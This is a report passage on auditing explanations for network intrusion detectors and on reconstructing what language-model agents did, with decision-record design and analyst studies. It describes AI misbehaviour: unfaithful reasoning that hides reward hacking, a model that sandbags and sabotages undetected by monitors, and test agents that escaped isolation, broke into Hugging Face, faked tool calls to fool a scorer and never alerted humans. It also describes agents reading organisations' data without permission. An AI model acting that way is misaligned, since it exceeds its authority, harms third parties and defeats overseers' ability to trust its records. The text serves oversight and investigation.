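Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, trained a neural network on alerts from the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology. The network separated important alerts from irrelevant ones almost perfectly. For 2,000 alerts, they replaced random groups of features with a baseline value and checked whether the output changed in proportion to those features' attributions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attributions predicted the changes exactly, and 0 that they did not predict them at all.

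*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four public intrusion datasets. The researchers tested each method in its standard form and in a form designed to respect the rules of network traffic. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks in both studies. DeepLIFT, the last method in the table, compares a neural network's internal activity for the record being explained with its activity for a reference record.

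| Method | Tallinn alerts | Public datasets, standard form | Public datasets, with traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

DeepLIFT clearly performed best in Tallinn but came third on the public datasets in standard form, while Integrated Gradients came last in Tallinn and second on those datasets. The studies used different networks and slightly different tests, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. But older work on security models also shows no consistent winner. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) found significant differences between six methods on malware detection and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2022), which compared methods on three security applications,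 singled out Integrated Gradients as effective. A vendor that cites a study to justify its choice of method should therefore have to repeat the test on its own model.

The averages also hide large differences between alerts. In Tallinn, the standard deviation for SHAP was 0.29 around an average of 0.40, so its explanations of some alerts must have been close to useless. The engineer needs to test the explanation in front of her to know whether it is one of these.

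The traffic rules matter because deletion can create records that could not exist. If a program takes the protocol from one connection and the other details from another, it may produce a connection that does not use TCP but carries TCP flags, or one whose average packet is longer than its longest. Such records never occur in real traffic, so a model's response to them is not evidence of how it handles real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that if a method queries models only with records that obey the rules, two models that agree on all those records will get the same explanation. Without this restriction, two filters that treat all real traffic identically can get different explanations.

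Repairing LIME's impossible records changed the sign of its correlation in five of twelve comparisons. In those five, LIME had seemed faithful to the model and now seemed to rank features the wrong way round, or the reverse. It is hard to say which result to believe, because the study also changed how LIME sampled records and did not check whether the replacement values in the deletion test obeyed the rules. Still, the result shows that a faithfulness score means little unless the vendor says what it put in place of the deleted features.

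Deleting a feature also misleads when the model can use another in its place, as the VPN detector did with its spare bytes. The engineer should remove such features together as well as separately, for example the number of bytes and the number of packets.

Deletion tests whether a model relied on a feature, while retraining without the feature tests whether other features can make up for its absence. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) used XGBoost to study attacks on connected devices. This method builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model's own importance measure put most of the weight on one feature, Number, but when Tolay removed it and retrained the model, the F1 score fell only from 0.985597 to 0.985574. Other features evidently carried much the same information, but the original model may still have relied on Number. An operator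 explaining a particular alert should therefore run deletion on the model that raised it.

### Stability and repeatability

Tolay also tested how much explanations change when the traffic changes slightly. He made small alterations to up to nine continuous measurements in each of 100 records, such as the packet rate and the time between packets. He kept only the alterations that left the model's verdict unchanged and its confidence within 0.05 of the original value. He then used Jaccard similarity to compare the five features that TreeSHAP ranked highest before and after each alteration. This measure is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

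The average similarity was 0.89 for a random forest, 0.87 for a single decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. The median for XGBoost was 0.67, which means that two lists of five features shared four. In a typical case, then, one of XGBoost's five main reasons changed although its decision did not. Doubling the size of the alterations lowered XGBoost's average similarity to 0.75.

The explanations in these results may still be correct, because a model can switch from one feature to another after a tiny change in the input, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The engineer can check this by running deletion on both versions of the record. If the model responds to the same features in the same way each time, the explanation is at fault. If its responses have changed, the model is unstable, which is a more serious problem for the operator than a faulty explanation.

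The Tallinn study measured how much explanations changed among similar alerts. The largest change was on average 0.0008 for DeepLIFT, 0.02 for SHAP, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.36 for LIME. The measure does not adjust for the size of the attributions, so a method that produces small attributions can look more stable than it is. LIME's result is still unsurprising, because LIME works from random samples.

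Because LIME samples at random, it may also explain the same alert differently on each run. El-Mahmoud and colleagues explained records repeatedly and measured how much the leading features overlapped. In six of their twelve settings, standard LIME produced the same leading features every time. With the version that respects traffic rules, the average overlap in those six settings fell to 0.575. The perfect scores therefore seem to have depended on standard LIME's sampling method. The team did not report how many features or runs it compared, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

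SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all had perfect repeatability in the same study because, with fixed settings, they did the same calculation each time. This helps an auditor reproduce an explanation, but the explanation can still be wrong. Engineers can also make LIME repeatable by using the same random numbers each time, but this hides the variation without reducing it. To test LIME's repeatability, they have to change the random numbers between runs and, if the explanations differ, increase the number of samples until the explanations are stable.

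### Agreement between methods

Practitioners often compare explanation methods, hoping that one will confirm another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs. Almost none of them compared the numbers, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things.

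The team then measured disagreement between six methods. On a neural network that used seven features to predict whether defendants would reoffend, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Pairs appeared to agree more when the team measured the share of features common to both top fives, but any two lists of five chosen from seven features must share at least three. With news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the leading words. But on images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely.

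Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts in which it appeared, but this preference is not evidence that its explanations were right.

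None of this data came from networks, but explanations of intrusion detectors also disagree. On the four intrusion datasets, the average rank correlation between pairs of explanations was only 0.26 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Many of these pairs involved different models as well as different methods, which would lower the agreement even if every explanation were faithful. But in one comparison where LIME and SHAP explained the same neural network, their correlation was −0.14.

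*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with a formal method that finds a smallest set of features responsible for a prediction. On CIC-IDS-2017, the simulated attacks described earlier, the average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The paper takes this as evidence that the formal method is more correct. But the formal method ranks features at only two levels, inside the set and outside it, so even a good ranking of 78 features could not match it closely. The formal method also measures something different from SHAP and LIME. For the worked alert, a formal explanation might consist of only the volume and the destination, if no possible hour could bring the score below 0.80. The hour could still have a Shapley value of 0.05.

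Some disagreement between explanations may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features. If byte and packet counts rise and fall together, one training run may produce a filter that uses mostly bytes, and the next one that uses mostly packets. A ranking that is faithful to each filter would then change between runs, so it would not be stable. An operator that retrains its filter every month should therefore expect the reasons it gives customers to change, and should group strongly correlated features under one name, such as "the size of the transfer".

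Two explanation methods can also agree and both be wrong. El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to the same neural network, with the same kind of reference record, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on three datasets. This agreement probably reflects what the methods shared more than it confirms that either was right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that their explanations agree, which means a developer can adjust the level of agreement.

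When methods disagree, the engineer should find out why before choosing between them. They may use different background data or measure different things, in which case she can report both results if she labels them properly. If they disagree about whether the new destination raised the score, she can settle the question by replacing it with a familiar one and checking whether the score falls, rather than by counting how many methods agree.

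### Choosing the background

The first calculation compared the flagged transfer with ordinary daytime ones. The hospital might object that its scans always go out at night, and ask why the filter flagged this transfer but not other hospitals' overnight backups. The engineer can answer by using those backups as the background, since they were all sent at about two in the morning, were about sixty gigabytes, and went to familiar destinations.

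This background has the same volume and hour as the alert, so substituting either value doesn't change the score. The score is 0.35 with the background's destination and 0.95 with the alert's, so the Shapley values are 0.60 for the destination and zero for the other two features. With the previous background, the volume was the main reason for the score, even though the filter and the alert were the same.

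Both answers are correct. The volume explains why the filter treated the transfer differently from ordinary traffic, but not why it treated the transfer differently from other backups. An operator could exploit this by picking the background that makes the filter look most sensible, and a reader who sees only the chart would not notice. Every attribution should therefore include its comparison, for example "compared with ordinary daytime transfers".

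Software defaults can be a poor choice. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' standard tests, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT used a reference record in which every input was zero, which may not resemble any real connection. For tree-based models, the team changed SHAP mainly by using only harmless traffic as the background. This raised the average deletion score for XGBoost from 0.58 to 0.71, but made almost no difference for random forests (0.79 to 0.80). Engineers should try at least two backgrounds that match questions people are likely to ask, and keep a separate one for customers with unusual traffic.

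### When to run the tests

Only some tests are fast enough to run during a shift. On Tolay's computer, TreeSHAP explained 5,000 records in 1.5 seconds for XGBoost but took 701 seconds for the random forest, whose explanations were the most stable. At that slower rate, explaining one alert takes 0.14 seconds, but the delay would add up if the operator explained every connection. The version of LIME that respects traffic rules took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, so repeating it twenty times would take over half a minute.

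Deletion needs only a few runs of the model for each leading feature, so the operator can attach the result to each alert. The operator can run the other tests in advance, on a sample that includes plenty of alerts from hospitals and other customers whom a mistake would harm, and repeat them after every retraining. If an explanation fails, the engineer should not present the ranking as the reason for the alert. She can still report what she measured directly, for example that a familiar destination would have lowered the score to 0.35. These tests do not measure whether such information helps analysts make better decisions.

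Explaining only the alerts halved the work when Tolay tried it on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, but it left every missed attack unexplained. After a theft of patient records, the regulator will want to know why the filter missed it. The operator can work that out later only if it has also kept records of traffic that raised no alert, along with the background and settings it uses for explanations. Keeping all of this would be expensive on a busy network, but the operator could keep everything for a few weeks and then only a sample, with longer periods for lines like the hospital's.

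## Explaining what a language-model agent did

A traffic filter gives each transfer a single score, so an engineer can change one input, run the filter again and see how the score changes. A language-model agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, may take hundreds of steps before it changes a router's settings. Each step depends on what the earlier ones returned, so a ranking of inputs would explain very little. Agents also write a great deal about what they are doing, but this text may not accurately explain their actions.

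### Reasoning, justification and record

Most agents write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they act. If the operator stored this text at the time, it proves that the model produced those words before the action. For example, if an agent writes that a router serves a hospital and then restarts the router anyway, the operator cannot claim afterwards that the agent lacked this information. But the text does not prove that the steps in it led to the action. If the text omits a piece of information, that proves even less, because a model can use information without mentioning it.

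People can also ask an agent afterwards why it acted. The model keeps no record of the computation behind the action, so it writes a justification that fits the conversation or a log. An engineer can test whether the justification draws on anything beyond the log by giving the same log to a different model and asking it to explain the decision as if it were its own. If the second justification is just as specific and convincing, the first probably came from the log too. The first justification may still direct the engineer to the step that matters among hundreds, but she has to check that step herself.

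The software around the model can keep a decision record of the inputs, model version, outputs, tool calls and approvals. If the agent could not alter the record, it can prove what the agent read, which command the agent sent and who approved the command. The record does not show why the model chose that command over another, so operators should store the model's written reasoning with it, labelled as model-generated.

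### How far written reasoning reflects what drove the output

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning included what had influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account would have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts included it in 25% of these cases and those of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

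In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These percentages probably do not apply to network agents. A model can pick a hinted answer without working anything out, but in a long fault investigation it can hardly keep track of intermediate results without writing them down. The models tested are also old by now. Still, the study shows that an auditor who finds nothing improper in a model's written reasoning cannot conclude that nothing improper influenced the decision.

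More recent models have not solved the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a person or program reading its reasoning was less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. The overview does not quantify the decrease in monitorability, but the system card calls it "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

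In most of these tests, the model was told to evade its monitors, so the results are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is reassuring only if the flags do not depend much on the model's reasoning, because otherwise some of the fall could be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

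The trend may continue for technical reasons. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts that Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

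A model upgrade can therefore make an agent's explanations worse even if nothing else changes. An operator can check for this by adapting Anthropic's design. The operator's engineers could give the agent the tickets for fifty past faults twice, the second time with an added line in which a senior colleague blames the new firmware. If the diagnosis switches to firmware in twenty cases and the agent's reasoning includes the colleague's remark in eight of them, the disclosure rate is 40%. Some diagnoses will switch by chance, so the engineers should also run the unaltered tickets twice to see how often that happens. They could repeat the test before each upgrade and keep the old model if the disclosure rate falls sharply.

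### What a decision record needs

The AI Act's logging requirement does not specify what an infrastructure system's logs must contain, so the operator has to decide. An agent's record needs at least the following fields.

| Field | What the software should store | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert, and every document and tool result the agent received, in order | What information the agent had |
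| Model and prompt version | The exact model and its settings, the operator's standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools | Which system acted, and whether anyone has changed it since |
| Tool calls | Each full command and the response to it | What the agent tried to do, and with what result |
| Permissions | The identity of this particular run and what it had access to | Whether the action was within its authority |
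| Approvals | Who approved the action, when, and the exact text they saw | Whether the agent did what the person approved |
| Time | A reading from a synchronised clock at every step | What came first |
| Tamper-evident link | A fingerprint of each entry that also covers the previous fingerprint | Whether anyone has altered or removed entries |

The tamper-evident link relies on a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. For entry number i, the software calculates:

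hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should send the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a party outside its control, such as an auditor. The auditor can then detect changes to any entry up to the last fingerprint it received.

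The link shows only that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, so an entry that was false from the start would go undetected. The router should therefore keep its own log of the commands it receives, on a system the agent cannot reach, so that an investigator can compare the two logs.

A complete record will also contain passwords and access tokens, which are dangerous to store. The software can replace each long random token with its fingerprint. Investigators can still tell whether two runs used the same token, but anyone who steals the log cannot use the token.

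### Reconstructing one configuration change

Suppose the telecom operator uses an agent that finds network faults and repairs them after an engineer approves. One night, the hospital complains that its scans reached the radiology service forty minutes late. The agent's record contains these entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:04:10 | An alert reports that link 7 has been at 96% of capacity for four minutes |
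| 02:04:31 | The traffic tool returns the largest flow on the link: 400 megabits per second, labelled "backup" |
| 02:04:50 | The agent opens the operator's procedure, which allows it to limit backups to 100 megabits per second on a congested link |
| 02:05:20 | The agent writes that a backup is congesting the link and that the procedure permits a limit |
| 02:05:40 | The agent proposes limiting the flow to 100 megabits per second until 06:00 |
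| 02:06:15 | The engineer on shift approves |
| 02:06:18 | The agent sends the command, without an end time, and the router confirms it |

The investigator starts with the router because its settings affected the hospital. The router's log shows that an account belonging to this run of the agent set a new limit at 02:06:18. If all the operator's agents shared one account, she would have to search every run active at the time.

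She then checks that the change accounts for the delay. The hospital started sending sixty gigabytes at 02:00, which takes twenty minutes at 400 megabits per second. By 02:06:18, it had sent 18.9 gigabytes. The remaining 41.1 gigabytes took almost 55 minutes at the reduced speed, which fully explains why the transfer finished at 03:01 instead of 02:20.

Next she compares the command with the approval. The engineer approved a limit until six in the morning, but the command had no end time, and the limit is still in place when she checks at nine o'clock. There is no mention of the mismatch in the agent's written reasoning. She finds it only because the record holds both the text the engineer saw and the command the router received.

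The traffic tool had wrongly labelled the flow as a backup. It took the label from a customer inventory, where someone had entered the hospital's line as a backup service because it was busiest at night. The agent's reasoning made sense given that label, and reading it more closely would not have exposed the mistake.

To find out whether the label led to the limit, the investigator can replay the run in a test environment with the stored inputs, both unchanged and with only the label changed from "backup" to "medical imaging". If the agent proposes the limit in nineteen of twenty replays with the original label and in three of twenty with the new one, she has good evidence that the label led to the limit, and the operator can tell the hospital so. The operator can also tell the regulator who is responsible for maintaining the inventory and why the operator's software accepted a command that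 differed from the approved proposal, neither of which the regulator could have learned from the agent's own account.

### Why running the model again may not reproduce the action

The investigator needs twenty replays because a language model usually chooses each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. Engineers can turn the randomness off, but parallel processors may still add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost tied. An exact repeat also becomes less likely as the number of steps grows. If each of twelve steps has a 95% chance of coming out as before, the agent repeats the whole sequence only about 54% of the time.

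The agent's surroundings also change. If the investigator runs the agent live at nine in the morning, link 7 is no longer congested, so the agent has nothing to repair. Replaying the stored tool results avoids this problem until the agent makes a tool call it did not make the first time, which has no stored result. The provider may also have updated the model under the same name or withdrawn it.

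If a re-run gives a different result, that does not show that the record is false, and an operator should not use one successful re-run as proof that the agent would never do what the record shows. The operator has to keep what the agent actually read and did. It cannot save money by storing only the first input and regenerating the rest when somebody asks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had written and done. They report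 their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The researchers had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By tracing messages back to the transcripts, they could establish who had found the stolen credentials, who had assigned work to whom, and how the attack grew out of earlier attempts to cheat on the test.

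The written reasoning was most valuable for explaining why the attack happened. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had solved their tasks. They could have submitted these and received full marks. But the agents had read a paper about the test, and they wrote that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 had written that they were looking for the scorer's code, information about it or access to it. Without this text, it would be very hard to explain why agents that already had the answers went on to break into another company. (An AI system classified these motives, and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully.)

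Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This finding corrects a more innocent account published in July by Fortune (2026), which drew on Hugging Face's post-mortem of the attack from the victim's side and suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. A few agents held back from particular actions and at least one declined to join, but such doubts rarely changed what agents did. In all the transcripts, the researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

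Statements like these are stronger evidence than an agent's claim to have followed the rules, because a model has no obvious reason to invent them. They also show that written reasoning can be very informative in long, difficult tasks, whatever the results on multiple-choice questions. But the agents may have been open because they did not expect anyone to read their reasoning. They tried hard to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" An operator should not count on the same candour from a model that has learned that its reasoning may be read.

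The tampering matters more for decision records. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in changing their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made a tool call appear to be something else. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the human investigators also relied mainly on these transcripts, and they could not rule out having missed subtler changes. A chain of fingerprints would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the software stored them.

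### What the investigation could not establish

The researchers could not test whether the agents' stated reasons had driven their behaviour, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the researchers could not access. For example, they could not tell the model that no scorer would read its transcript and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the company stopped all use of the model on 25 July, a few days before the researchers arrived. Shutting down a dangerous model is sensible, but the developer or operator should keep a copy that investigators can run in isolation. OpenAI moved copies into restricted storage, so the experiment may still be possible.

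The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. Tests on about 139,000 known times gave a median error of 12 seconds, with 99.8% of estimates within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. This was accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but would not have been for the router, where the investigator had to know the order of an approval and a command only three seconds apart.

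The researchers also had to find out how much activity was missing from their transcripts. The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered that some tool calls were false only after OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely or certain author for six more, which left one unexplained. An auditor can check an operator's records the same way, by taking a hundred configuration changes from the routers' own logs and counting how many she can trace to a run of the agent.

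Each transcript ran to millions of words, too many for the three researchers to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The researchers caught several errors in the model's work and expect that others remain. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could have made its summaries too charitable, and the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An operator that uses a model to summarise an agent's logs faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and should at least use a different model from the agent's and have people check a sample of the summaries against the original entries.

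The agreed scope did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI offers an explanation based on a review of the model's reasoning during training. According to OpenAI, some training tasks were impossible because of faulty tools or missing internet access, and the model was sometimes rewarded for getting around the restrictions. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became much more common. This explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not check it.

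OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that OpenAI was the attacker by comparing ordinary records, without any help from the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that one of OpenAI's hostnames had appeared in its investigation.

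OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents that were using a software repository as an improvised message board. The staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The people responsible for incident response only understood the significance of the messages later. For anyone holding OpenAI to account, the reasons for the staff's advice matter at least as much as what the agents wrote, and only people at OpenAI can explain those reasons.

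OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is easy to believe, because the agents wrote so openly about the attack. The system may not do as well with a model like Astra, which is less likely to write down incriminating information.

### Intrusions that the victims did not notice

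In October 2026, India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during tests by the agents' developers. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*, the agents read business records that contained personal data and confidential material. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but none of these organisations had detected the access. Each found out because the AI developer had reviewed its agents' activity and chosen to report it.

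CERT-In's finding covers only cases that developers disclosed, so it does not show how often victims miss such intrusions. An organisation that caught an agent without a developer's help might not be included, and neither would one whose intruder's developer never looked for the intrusion or never reported it. The agents used credentials and connection settings that had been left exposed in places such as public code repositories, which helps explain why these organisations noticed nothing. Someone using a valid credential can look like an employee at work to the organisation's own software.

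The victims therefore depend on the developers for almost any explanation. An organisation's access log might show that an account opened 400 customer records at 03:20, but only the developer's records can show why it did so and what happened to the data afterwards. The organisation should ask for the times, the credential the agent used, the records it read, whether any copies remain, and the written reasoning that led to the access. It can compare most of this with its own log. If the developer reports 150 records and the log shows 400, either one of the figures is wrong or somebody else was using the same credential.

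The public cannot make such a comparison. According to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*, CERT-In did not name the organisations, the developers or the models, or say how many organisations and records were involved. Withholding the victims' names is reasonable while they are still closing their security gaps. There is less reason to withhold the totals, because outsiders need them to judge how serious the problem is.

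Some of CERT-In's recommendations would make it easier to reconstruct what an agent did. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In advises firms that deploy agents to give each run its own short-lived identity with limited access. An investigator could then trace an action to a single run, which is much harder when many agents share a credential, as OpenAI's did. CERT-In also tells organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. Like the AI Act's six months, this may be too short, especially for intrusions that the victim does not notice, because the logs could be deleted before anyone checks them.

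## Giving explanations to the people who run the system

Analysts and engineers on shift have to decide while an alert is still open, whereas decision records mostly help people who investigate afterwards. An explanation can help staff notice that the AI is wrong, but it can also make the wrong answer more convincing. Operators tend to assume that explanations help staff decide well, which experiments support only in part.

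### Experiments with security analysts

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested it for the company on 167 professional security analysts, who each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a short written justification for it. A control group of 52 worked without any AI. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

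The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue: a malicious email with the verdict "harmless" and a harmless one with the verdict "malicious". Each came with a false justification that fitted the email. The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict, which the control group never saw.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
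|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", planted error | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", planted error | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's advice missed 46% of the planted malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group. The difference on planted false alarms was small enough to be due to chance. The advice did help with the other harmless emails. Analysts who saw it wrongly flagged 14% of them, compared with 35% in the control group.

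But the advice does not seem to have helped analysts tell when the agent was wrong. When the agent's verdict was "harmless", analysts who saw it agreed 40 percentage points more often if the verdict was right than if it was wrong. In the control group, the gap was 48 points. For "malicious" verdicts, the gap was 34 points in both groups.

There are some excuses for the analysts. Bono had told them that "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and had made sure that the false justifications did not obviously contradict the emails. Nobody saw the verdict without the justification, so the trial cannot show which of the two misled them. Both groups took about the same time, apparently 50.5 minutes with the agent and 56.9 without. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they only add up as minutes.)

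Bono reports that the agent helped analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from letting analysts skip the emails the agent called harmless, and only 17% from its verdicts and explanations. He recommends skipping these emails because analysts usually agree with those verdicts anyway. However, if everyone skips them, nobody catches the malicious emails the agent misses. At the rates in the table, analysts reviewing 20 such emails would catch about 11 if they saw the agent's verdicts and about 17 if they didn't. An operator that adopts this workflow should at least have someone review a sample of the dismissed emails without seeing the verdict.

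*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged sixteen simulated alerts, four in each style.

| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reasons, two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
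| Counterfactual, sometimes with sliders to try changes | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The difference between the two most accurate styles was not statistically significant. Both let participants look further into the AI's answer, whereas some less experienced participants accepted the written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not include a condition without explanations or report accuracy separately for alerts where the AI was wrong. The results may therefore help an operator choose between styles, but they do not show that any style protects against bad advice. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) did compare alerts with and without explanations, and found that SHAP charts made no significant difference to how well people handled simplified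 alerts.

Many other studies measure whether people trust or like explanations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), full explanations raised software engineers' average trust from 3.41 to 3.99 on a five-point scale. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, had only 15 participants and relied on self-reports. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 security staff and interviewed 24. Participants said they would accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a risk for operators, because a vendor could satisfy such customers by improving the explanations without improving the model.

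These studies involved security analysts and software engineers. Network engineers may rely on advice differently because they can often check a proposed change against the state of the network, so an operator needs to test this with its own staff.

### Why a plausible explanation can mislead

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the effect of an AI's explanations from the effect of its advice. In it, 306 online workers judged ten loan applications, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, while four others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or a chat.

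When people were right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time on average. Those with the dashboard kept it 29% of the time, and those with a chat run by a language model 11%. Explanations also seemed to make people more willing to accept correct advice when they were wrong, though the increase was significant for only one of the chats. These effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly, at 62% without explanations and 63% to 67% with them. Sessions averaged 22 minutes without explanations and 34 to 62 minutes with them.

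The paper suggests that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The group that chatted with the language model was the worst at identifying which features the AI relied on, yet it followed the AI's advice at least as often as any other group.

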